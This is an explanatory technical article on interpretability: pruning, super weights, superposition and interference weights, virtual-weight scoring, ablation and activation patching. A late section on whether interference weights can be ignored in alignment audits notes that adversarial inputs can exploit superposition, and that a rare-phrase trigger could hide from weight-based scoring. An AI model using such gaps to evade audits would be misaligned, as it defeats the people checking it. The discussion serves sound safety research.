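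The researchers removed half of the weights in each linear layer of LLaMA-7B without retraining. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The intact model scored 5.68. Magnitude pruning raised this to 17.29, and Wanda to only 7.26. SparseGPT, which accounts for interactions between weights and adjusts the ones that remain, scored 7.22.

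A control experiment helps explain the difference. When weights were compared only with others on the same input, Wanda and magnitude pruning ranked them identically, because the input norm was the same for every weight in the comparison. The resulting perplexity of 8.86 was worse than Wanda's usual result, but this comparison avoided nearly three quarters of the damage done by ordinary magnitude pruning. Much of that damage therefore seems to come from comparing weights whose inputs have different scales.

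Recent tests find a much larger gap when more weights go. These are perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026):

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.00 | 6.92 | 7.00 |
| 60% | 1,920 | 10.79 | 10.20 |
| 70% | 50,000 | 77.08 | 27.77 |
| 80% | 110,000 | 2,226 | 119.4 |

The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so removing 70% of the weights by magnitude leaves it worse than a model that guesses uniformly. The other two methods eventually fail as well. Interactions between weights probably matter more as more are removed, which would fit SparseGPT's advantage over Wanda at 70% and 80%.

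Pruning by weight size can work poorly even in large models. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), removing half the weights of Llama 3.1 405B by magnitude gave a perplexity of 40.27, compared with 2.75 for Wanda and 2.59 for SparseGPT. With 65% of the weights removed, the perplexities were 11,215, 5.64 and 4.86, respectively. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), Wanda++ also uses gradients computed over a whole block of layers and improves on Wanda's perplexity by up to 32%.

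### The super weight

In the most extreme case, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set just one of LLaMA-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and the model wrote gibberish. When they instead kept this weight and removed the 7,000 largest others, some of which were larger than it, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

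They found the weight by running the model on one prompt and looking for spikes in the values entering and leaving the output matrix of each MLP layer. In an early layer, one input and one output were both very large, and the super weight connects them. It multiplies a large activation into a far larger one, which the residual stream carries through the rest of the model. Removing the weight shrinks that activation by 75%.

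The huge activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt and resembles the constant source described earlier. The model still needs it. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight and restored the activation by hand, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without the weight, the model gives too much probability to common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

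Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test. Removing the published super weights, one to six per model, wrecked all five models they tried. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. They had no published super weight locations for five other models, so they removed the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix, and perplexity hardly changed. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were larger than those in OLMo-1B.

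This is good evidence that size alone doesn't identify super weights. Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that some models have no super weights, but their experiment can't establish that because they didn't look for activation spikes in the second group of models. Those models may have super weights that are not among their largest weights.

### Why pruning by size often works anyway

Magnitude pruning has worked well in smaller networks. According to Turner and colleagues, it can remove around 90% of the parameters of vision models without reducing accuracy if the network is retrained afterwards.

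An experiment in *Dense neural networks as sparse graphs and the lightning initialization* suggests how much information the large weights can hold. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 98.12% accuracy. They kept only the largest 20% of its connections, set each to +0.1 or −0.1 according to its sign, and trained again. The new network reached 98.01%, and its weights correlated at 0.998 with the corresponding weights in the original.

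They attribute this to the neurons having outputs in a comparable range. Saliency suggests the same explanation, because if all the curvatures are similar, ranking weights by ½Hw² is the same as ranking them by size. Weight decay also helps by shrinking weights that do little to reduce the loss, and retraining can repair mistakes made in pruning.

These successes are weaker evidence about circuits than they seem. They show that a network can do without the removed weights, on average over the test data, but not that it wasn't using them. In the saturating unit with weights 5 and 3, magnitude pruning would remove the 3 without harm, but removing the 5 instead would be just as harmless, and the original unit used both. Retraining makes the evidence weaker still, since the remaining weights may take over work that the removed ones used to do. The remaining weights also aren't a circuit for any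 particular behaviour. Half of LLaMA-7B is still more than 3 billion weights, which is why Gao and colleagues learned a separate mask for each task.

### Networks in which all weights have the same size

Wiring can be hard to interpret even when all nonzero weights are the same size. In *Analysis of structure and dynamics in three-neuron motifs*, Krauss, Zankl and colleagues (2018) studied every network of three neurons in which each connection, including those from a neuron to itself, is −1, 0 or +1. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 such networks, or 3,411 if we ignore how the neurons are numbered. Each neuron is on or off, and its probability of being on at the next step is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the sum of its inputs. Three neurons have eight possible joint states, so an 8-by-8 table of transition probabilities fully describes how a network behaves.

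For every pair of networks, the researchers counted the connections that differed and measured the distance between the two transition tables, using the numbering of neurons that made each distance smallest. The two measures had only a very weak positive correlation, so networks with similar wiring often behaved quite differently. Behaviour was strongly related to the balance between excitatory (+1) and inhibitory (−1) connections, but not to the share of connections that were nonzero.

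A weight's effect depends partly on the receiving neuron's other inputs, because the neuron's response is nonlinear. Adding a connection of weight +1 from an active neuron raises the receiving neuron's probability of being on from 0.50 to 0.73 if its other inputs sum to 0, but only from 0.88 to 0.95 if they sum to 2, an increase about a third as large.

The way Krauss and colleagues measured wiring probably also weakened the correlation. Their count treats a change from −1 to +1 the same as a change from −1 to 0, although the first alters the sum by twice as much. The nine weights still determine a network's behaviour completely, since the whole transition table can be calculated from them, but networks with similar weights don't necessarily behave alike.

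## How does superposition fill the weights with connections a model does not use?

The virtual weight between two features is zero only if the direction one writes to is orthogonal to the direction the other reads from. A 256-dimensional space has at most 256 mutually orthogonal directions, so a model that represents more features than that has them in superposition, and some of their directions must overlap. Each overlap produces a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the model uses the connection.

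### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to analyse in detail. Each network uses a matrix W to compress a list of feature values, x, into fewer dimensions, and then tries to restore the list. Its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a set of biases, constants that the network adds to the sums. WᵀW contains the virtual weights from every input feature to every output. Since the task is only to copy each feature, the ideal WᵀW is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

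With five features, two dimensions and each feature active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1, each virtual weight is the cosine of the angle between two of them. That is 0.309 for neighbours, which are 72 degrees apart, and −0.809 for the other pairs, which are 144 degrees apart:

| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
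| to 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| to 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| to 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| to 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| to 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

The ideal matrix has five nonzero entries, and this one has 25.

Suppose feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others are 0. Without a bias, the outputs would be 1, 0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309, since the ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros. A bias of −0.309 removes the two unwanted 0.309 outputs, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.691. Making every direction about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.447 brings feature 1 back to 1, and the trained networks made a similar adjustment. The 20 unwanted weights then have no effect on the outputs as long as only one feature is active.

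Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active, with directions of length 1 again. Each lowers the other's sum by 0.809, so both sums are 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118 and both outputs are zero. Feature 2 is inactive, but it is a neighbour of both, so its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309.

This interference does little harm only if features are rarely active at the same time. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, then whenever feature 1 is active there is about a 10% chance that feature 3 or feature 4 is active too. If each is active half the time, the chance is 75%. Elhage and colleagues found that when features were active all the time, the networks represented only the most important ones, one per dimension. Superposition also never gave a net benefit in networks without the ReLU, which cannot filter out the false readings.

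Networks can compute in superposition as well as store features. Finding the absolute value of a number normally takes two ReLU units, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to do this for 100 features, and when the features were rarely active, some units served several features at once. For example, a unit might have input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. If only the second feature is active, at −1, the unit's value is 0.5. This gives the correct output of 1 for the second feature, but also 0.25 for the first, which should be 0. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the unit's value is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for the first feature but also 4 for the second. A separate unit corrects this larger error by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever the first feature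 is active.

Based on these results, Elhage and colleagues suggested that trained networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks. If so, the sparse connections researchers hope to read belong to the simulated larger network, and the dense weights are a compressed version of it.

### Separating real weights from interference

In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat the pentagon kind of network as a very simple circuit whose job is to copy each feature. Compression adds connections that this job doesn't need, which they call interference weights and define in two ways.

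Interference can be defined in two ways. It can be the difference between the virtual weights we observe and the ones we would get if we trained all the virtual weights directly as separate numbers, without the bottleneck. The other definition classifies each observed weight by itself, as real if removing it would raise the loss and as interference if removing it would lower the loss or make no difference.

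The definitions agree about the weight of −0.809 from feature 1 to feature 3. Its ideal value is 0, and removing it lets feature 3 read 0.691 instead of 0 when both features are active. They can disagree about the weight of 0.309 from feature 1 to feature 2. Its ideal value is also 0, but when features 1 and 2 are active together, it cancels the bias, so feature 2 reads exactly 1 instead of 0.691. If those two features often occur together, the weight lowers the loss and is therefore real by the second definition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes the more general point that interference between strongly correlated features can reinforce the signal.

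In their first experiment, Olah and colleagues put 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time, and trained the network twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Earlier comparisons of one-layer language models showed a similar pattern, which suggests those models contain interference weights too.

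In a copying circuit, every real weight should be 1, so size separates real weights from interference fairly well. But most circuits need connections of different strengths. Suppose the pentagon network should copy feature 2 in full but multiply feature 1 by 0.2. If output 1 reads along feature 1's direction, scaled by 0.2, the real weight from feature 1 to output 1 is 0.2. The interference weight from feature 1 to output 2 is still 0.309, so ranking by size puts this interference weight above the real one.

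Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, which compresses a sparse circuit connecting 128 inputs to 128 outputs through 16 dimensions. The circuit's real weights are between 0 and 1. With their settings, only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections should be nonzero, but compression makes nearly all the others nonzero too. The real and interference weights strongly overlap in size.

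Some interference weights are large because they connect features that are rarely active together, so there is little pressure during training to shrink them. In another experiment, the researchers divided 200 features into two sets that were never active at the same time. Virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

### How many circuits fit

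Storing features in superposition is much easier than computing with them. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates how many small circuits can share one large network. If the network has D neurons per layer, each circuit has d, and at most z circuits are active at a time, the number that fit is roughly

D² / (z²d²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. A network with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold about 40,000 circuits of width 10 if only five were active at once, whereas giving each circuit its own neurons would leave room for 1,000. The number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D.

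Computation is harder because a circuit's weights remain in the network when the circuit is idle. Signals from active circuits leak into idle ones, pass through their weights, and return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. The amount of noise therefore depends on the total number of circuits, not just on how many are active.

Other theoretical work also finds that capacity grows faster than the number of neurons, up to a limit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a deep network of width d can emulate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Since a layer with n neurons has about n² weights, the number of parameters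 is a reasonable guide to how many features a network can compute.

### Using coactivation to filter virtual weights

Ameisen and colleagues found interference in the virtual weights between their transcoder features. One feature in their 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no obvious relation to games. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together, so the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how much its two features coincide.

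Let V_ij be the virtual weight from feature i to a later feature j, and let a_i and a_j be their activations. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)],

where E is an average over tokens and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. It is the average amount that feature i contributes directly to feature j, counting only tokens on which j is active. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This target-weighted version (TWERA) is

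TWERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j].

Suppose the target is active on two tokens out of 100, with a value of 9 on one and 1 on the other. Three source features each have a value of 1 when active:

| Source is active | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| only when the target is off | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| on the target's strong token | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| on the target's weak token | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

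The largest virtual weight drops to the bottom under both measures, but only TWERA distinguishes the other two.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Two of the sensible connections from the original ranking, to another game-name feature and to one about ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top. But many connections with tiny virtual weights also received high scores, so TWERA partly ranks features by how often they occur together, whether or not one affects the other much. It also handles inhibition badly. If a strong negative weight always keeps its target off, the two features never occur together, and the weight scores zero despite its strong effect.

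The researchers then checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share linked features that were never active together. This suggests that those weights are interference, but a larger sample might include tokens on which the connections matter.

In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) also combine the overlap between features with statistics on their activity. They found that constrained architectures for sparse autoencoders mainly reduce overlap between features that are active together, which is the overlap that has consequences.

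### Interference in a trained language model

In their *Transformer Circuits Thread* note, Turner, Wu and Batson demonstrated that a particular weight in a real language model was interference, which none of the work above had done. Their model is a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code, with 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It doesn't rescale its residual stream, so its virtual weights are exact.

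They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, and wrote out every virtual weight. The input to each is one of 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions in the text, or a transcoder feature. The model's dimensions imply these totals:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
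| Token or position to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, in attention scores | 104.9 million |

The model has about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 for every parameter, so they can't all vary independently. For example, the direct connections from tokens to logits form a table of 16.8 million numbers, but the model computes it from an embedding and an unembedding that together have only 2.1 million. Adjusting the model to improve one entry changes many others.

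One of those entries is the direct path's largest virtual weight from the token "IN". It raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. If training had adjusted this weight separately, there would have been no reason for it to become large. When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", it still correctly predicts "E". The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but all three score "E" fairly highly.

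#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Let p be the probabilities on a given token and let a be the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p(a) = Σ p_k a_k² − (Σ p_k a_k)² is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probabilities. A weight that raised every logit equally would score zero, as it should, because the probabilities would stay the same.

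If a weight w affects only the logit of token j, and its source has activation s, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)].

Effectiveness is half the squared weight times a curvature, like the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage. Suppose the source has an activation of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.4 has an effectiveness of 0.03. The second weight is a sixth of the size but about 67 times as effective.

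Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative scores. For a weight to a single logit, it is

E[ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j = t)],

where t is the token that actually comes next. Suppose s and w are both 1 and the model gives token j a probability of 0.2. If j comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86. If something else comes next, removing it lowers the loss by 0.14. On tokens like this, the weight is helpful overall only if j comes next more than about 13.5% of the time.

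Many weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens to determine whether a typical weight was helpful. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is easier to judge because "utions" never follows "IN". The positive term is therefore always zero and the logarithm is always negative, so the weight can only do harm. It has little effect, though, because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations.

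#### When large weights are useful and when they aren't

Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights connect it to a Chinese full stop and to tokens that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These connections are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes their order.

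Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves these down, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

The line-break feature described earlier, whose two inputs from position nearly cancel, shows how effectiveness can correct a misleading reading. Its most effective direct weights are negative ones from whitespace tokens and the weight from the line break itself. Attention provides a similar signal at all these tokens when the surrounding text looks like code. The negative weights suppress the feature at most of the whitespace tokens, so it responds mainly at line breaks. A reader looking for the largest positive inputs would miss this, because the feature depends more on inhibition than on excitation.

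To see whether these cases were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. The least effective weights neither helped nor hurt, moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense for a trained model, since training would strongly tend to change a weight that was both harmful and highly effective.

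### What remains after pruning

The team then removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, lowest first, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 8.32 nats per token and the intact model's loss is 3.38, so the model's weights reduce the loss by about 4.94 nats per token.

| Virtual weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
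|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 85% of the virtual weights loses only about 1.4% of what the model has learned. Pruning by size does much worse at every level. But the 50 million virtual weights that remain are still about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of them, which roughly matches that count, makes performance collapse.

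They also asked how sparse the model could become if they removed only weights that weren't helpful. Of 7,765 randomly sampled weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. About half of all useless weights would also come out slightly positive by chance, so that figure alone is weak evidence that the weights help. But tens of percent were still helpful when the researchers required the 95% confidence interval to exclude zero.

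Most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues added up the helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample and estimated that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total, and 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping only the 2.4% would leave about 8 million weights, less than three times the original 2.9 million parameters. However, the sum treats each weight as if it were the only one removed, and removing many together can have a different effect.

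A method that scores weights jointly might do somewhat better. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a model's components. They repeatedly choose a random number k, keep roughly the top k components, replace the rest with values from another input, and adjust the ranking to reduce the loss. Because the components are tested in combination, the ranking can reflect interactions between them. But Turner and colleagues doubt that any method of scoring the existing virtual weights will yield a much sparser model.

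#### The case for a different basis

In their view, the remaining density comes from describing the model in terms of individual tokens and features. Suppose the model has learned that a token that ends a word is usually followed by one that begins a word. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, that rule takes a million token-to-token weights, all of them helpful. A description that included the categories "ends a word" and "begins a word" would need only 2,000 connections between tokens and categories, plus one between the categories. Filtering out interference can't simplify the description this way, because none of the million weights is interference.

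The parameter count supports this explanation. The model's 331 million virtual weights come from 2.9 million parameters, so tens of millions of helpful weights must contain a lot of repetition. A simpler description might still not be readable, since the original parameters are also a compact description and nobody can read them.

Turner and colleagues haven't found a better basis, but researchers could use their measures to recognise one. In a good basis, most weights should be ineffective or harmful, and the few helpful ones should be enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Their current basis has known flaws. Some transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too.

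#### What one layer can and can't establish

The evidence for interference is unusually clear in a one-layer model. Both ends of the connection from "IN" to "utions" are tokens, so the result doesn't depend on whether a transcoder found the right features. Such cases are rare in larger models, where most virtual weights connect learned features whose meaning is uncertain.

The model had not converged, so longer training might have removed some of the interference, but probably not all of it. Olah and colleagues found interference weights even in toy models they trained to convergence, where the weights formed more regular patterns.

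A bigger limitation is that a one-layer model may lack the interference that matters most in deep networks, because noise from idle circuits first appears in the second layer of computation, according to *Circuits in Superposition 2*. The measurements are also hard to extend. Turner and colleagues could not practically calculate helpfulness for every weight even in this tiny model, and effectiveness becomes impractical to calculate in frontier models for weights that don't lead directly to logits. Researchers may have to use measures that need less computation, such as TWERA, although they can still check these against helpfulness on a small sample of weights.

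### Can safety researchers ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues think that interference weights can probably be ignored when judging whether a model is aligned, or at least that they matter much less than real weights. Training produces real weights because they reduce the loss, and interference weights only as a side effect. A goal or strategy that a model acquired in training should therefore depend mainly on real weights. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the answer may determine whether a whole model can be analysed from its weights.

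The main reason for doubt is adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. Interference is harmless on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose inputs that activate many. Suppose 10,000 features each have an interference weight of 0.01 to some target feature. Raising one by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the target, but raising all of them by that amount adds 1, which may be as much as the target's normal activation.

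The link is well established in toy models. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between their features. A standard search method found very similar attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). The share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' overlaps became more similar.

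Robustness also affects superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy models on adversarial examples, which reduced superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, offers an explanation based on a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that an attacker could easily disrupt. After adversarial training, the model had dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones, which then overlapped less.

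The evidence from realistic models is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, but mostly in classifiers where they had added a narrow layer that forces superposition. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct an image classifier's activations more accurately when the classifier has been adversarially trained, which suggests less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real model to see whether its robustness changed.

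If interference does make large models easier to attack, an analysis that leaves it out can describe what a model normally does but can't rule out what an attacker could make it do. Deleting interference weights from the description also leaves them in the model. Turner and colleagues point out that no edit to the original parameters corresponds to removing a single virtual weight.

Filtering may also discard connections that the model uses. Turner and colleagues averaged effectiveness over 537 million tokens, and about 16 million of the virtual weights scored exactly zero. Many of these are probably interference, but a connection that matters only on inputs missing from the sample would get the same score. For example, if a model had learned to behave differently in response to a rare phrase that never appeared in the scoring data, the connections that recognise the phrase could look as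 useless as the one from "IN" to "utions".

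## How do ablation, patching and flip-influence graphs measure connections?

Helpfulness measures the effect of removing a single weight. Researchers can intervene in the same way on units, attention heads and whole layers, and compare the result with an unmodified run. The measured effect depends on what they replace the part with and where they measure the change.

### What to put in a removed unit's place

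A network can't run with a number missing, so every ablation needs a replacement value. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input, often one picked at random.

Suppose a unit has a value of 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the next unit outputs ReLU(value − 3). On an input where the first unit's value is 6, the ablations give different answers:

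| Ablation | Value put in | Next unit's output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 1 or 3 | −2 or 0 |

Zero ablation measures everything the unit supplies, including the 4 it supplies on every input. The other two measure only the part that varies, so they can make a necessary unit seem unimportant. For example, LLaMA-7B's super weight produces a huge activation that is the same size for every prompt, so mean ablation would hardly change it, even though the model depends on it.

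Replacing a unit's value with its average can give later units a value they have never received. For example, a unit that is always either −1 or +1 may have a mean of 0. Resampling inserts only values that the unit takes, but a single draw may match the original, so researchers have to average over many draws.

If O(x) is the output we care about, such as the logit of the right answer, the effect of ablating a component u is O(x) minus the same output with u replaced. Each component requires a separate run, so ablating GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time takes 156 runs per input, plus one run without ablation for comparison.

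An ablation tests only one replacement value, and testing a range of values can be more informative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) asked a model to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas, and multiplied one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. The neuron responds to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. In most examples, adjusting it could change the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas).

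### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be the earlier sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, and the corrupted one might make Mary the giver, so that the right answer becomes John. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the corrupted prompt for a baseline. The corrupted run is then repeated once for each component u, with u's activation copied from the clean run. The effect is

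E_u = O(corrupted run with u from the clean run) − O(corrupted run),

where O is the logit of the clean prompt's answer. If Mary's logit is 10 in the clean run, 6 in the corrupted run and 9 with one head patched, that head has an effect of 3, or three quarters of the gap.

Patching can also copy a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is resample ablation with a chosen input. This tests whether the clean run needs the component, whereas copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. If two heads can each supply the name alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but disrupting only one doesn't change the answer.

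The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects the result. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026) patched GPT-2 Small's residual stream at every layer and token, using three kinds of corruption on sentences of this type. The largest average effects were about 3.2 logits when a distractor replaced one name, 5.5 when the two names changed places, and 1.3 when only the subject of the second sentence changed. The tokens with the strongest effects also differed, although the signal was concentrated in layers 5 to 10. Each average comes from only eight examples, but some dependence on the corruption is built into the method, because a component with the same activation in both runs has a patch effect of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it.

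### Connections instead of components

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, so effects along different connections can cancel. Suppose unit u outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later unit v outputs 2u, another later unit w outputs 1 − u, and the final output is v + w. Changing u from 0 to 1 raises v by 2 and lowers w by 1, so the final output rises by only 1.

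| Patched into the corrupted run | v | w | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| u, for all its readers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the edge from u to v | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the edge from u to w | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

To patch the edge from u to v, the researcher gives v the clean value of u while other components, such as w, still receive the corrupted value. This is easy in a transformer because v's input is a sum that includes u's output. The researcher can subtract u's corrupted output from v's input and add the clean output without directly changing any other component's input.

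Path patching does the same for a chain of edges. To test the path from u through v to the output, the researcher recomputes v with the clean value of u and sends v's new value only to the output. All components off the path keep their values from the corrupted run. Path patching can therefore separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through a particular later head.

Edges far outnumber components. Each head in GPT-2 Small has separate query, key and value inputs, and each of these has an edge from the token embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. Including the edges into the MLPs and the final output, the total is 32,491.

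In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search through these edges in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the edge. Otherwise it restores the original signal.

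One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 edges, about 0.2% of the total, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

This is an example of a sparse computation over a task, although the count depends on the threshold. ACDC removes an edge that carries the same signal on both prompts, even if the model's output depends on it. Removals are permanent, so the order of testing can also affect which edges remain. If either of two edges would be enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

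### Replacing the runs with a gradient

Testing 32,491 edges one at a time takes 32,491 runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together by treating the network as if it were linear near the corrupted run. If a_u is u's activation,

E_u ≈ (a_u in the clean run − a_u in the corrupted run) · ∂O/∂a_u,

where the derivative is the slope of the output with respect to u in the corrupted run. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope for every component. For the edge from u to v, the formula uses the slope with respect to v's input instead.

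| In GPT-2 Small, for one prompt or pair of prompts | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Ablate each head and MLP layer | 157 forward |
| Patch each head and MLP layer | 158 forward |
| Patch each edge | 32,493 forward |
| Estimate every edge by attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |

Like saliency, the estimate is reliable only for small changes. Suppose patching adds 3 to the sum of the saturating unit, whose output stays between 0 and 1. If the sum starts at −1, it rises to 2 and the output goes from 0 to 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at −1 is zero. If the sum starts at 0.5, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 3, but the output rises by only 0.5.

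Averaging the slope over the whole distance between the two runs corrects both errors. Between −1 and 2, the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, which gives 3 × 1/3 = 1. Between 0.5 and 3.5, it is 1 for a sixth of the way, which gives 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. In a real network, many activations change together, so the correction is not exact for each edge. It also requires a few extra passes.

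Benchmarks now compare these methods directly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores a circuit by how much of the model's performance it recovers:

(circuit − everything patched out) / (full model − everything patched out).

A circuit that scores 3 where the full model scores 4 and the fully patched one scores 0 gets 0.75. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, the benchmark combines this ratio over circuits of many sizes. One version of the score rewards high performance, while the other penalizes any departure from the full model, even when the circuit does the task better. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep, as *Matryoshka Attribution* does, performed best, so searching edge by edge is no longer the obvious choice, even when there is enough compute for it.

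### Graphs of patch effects

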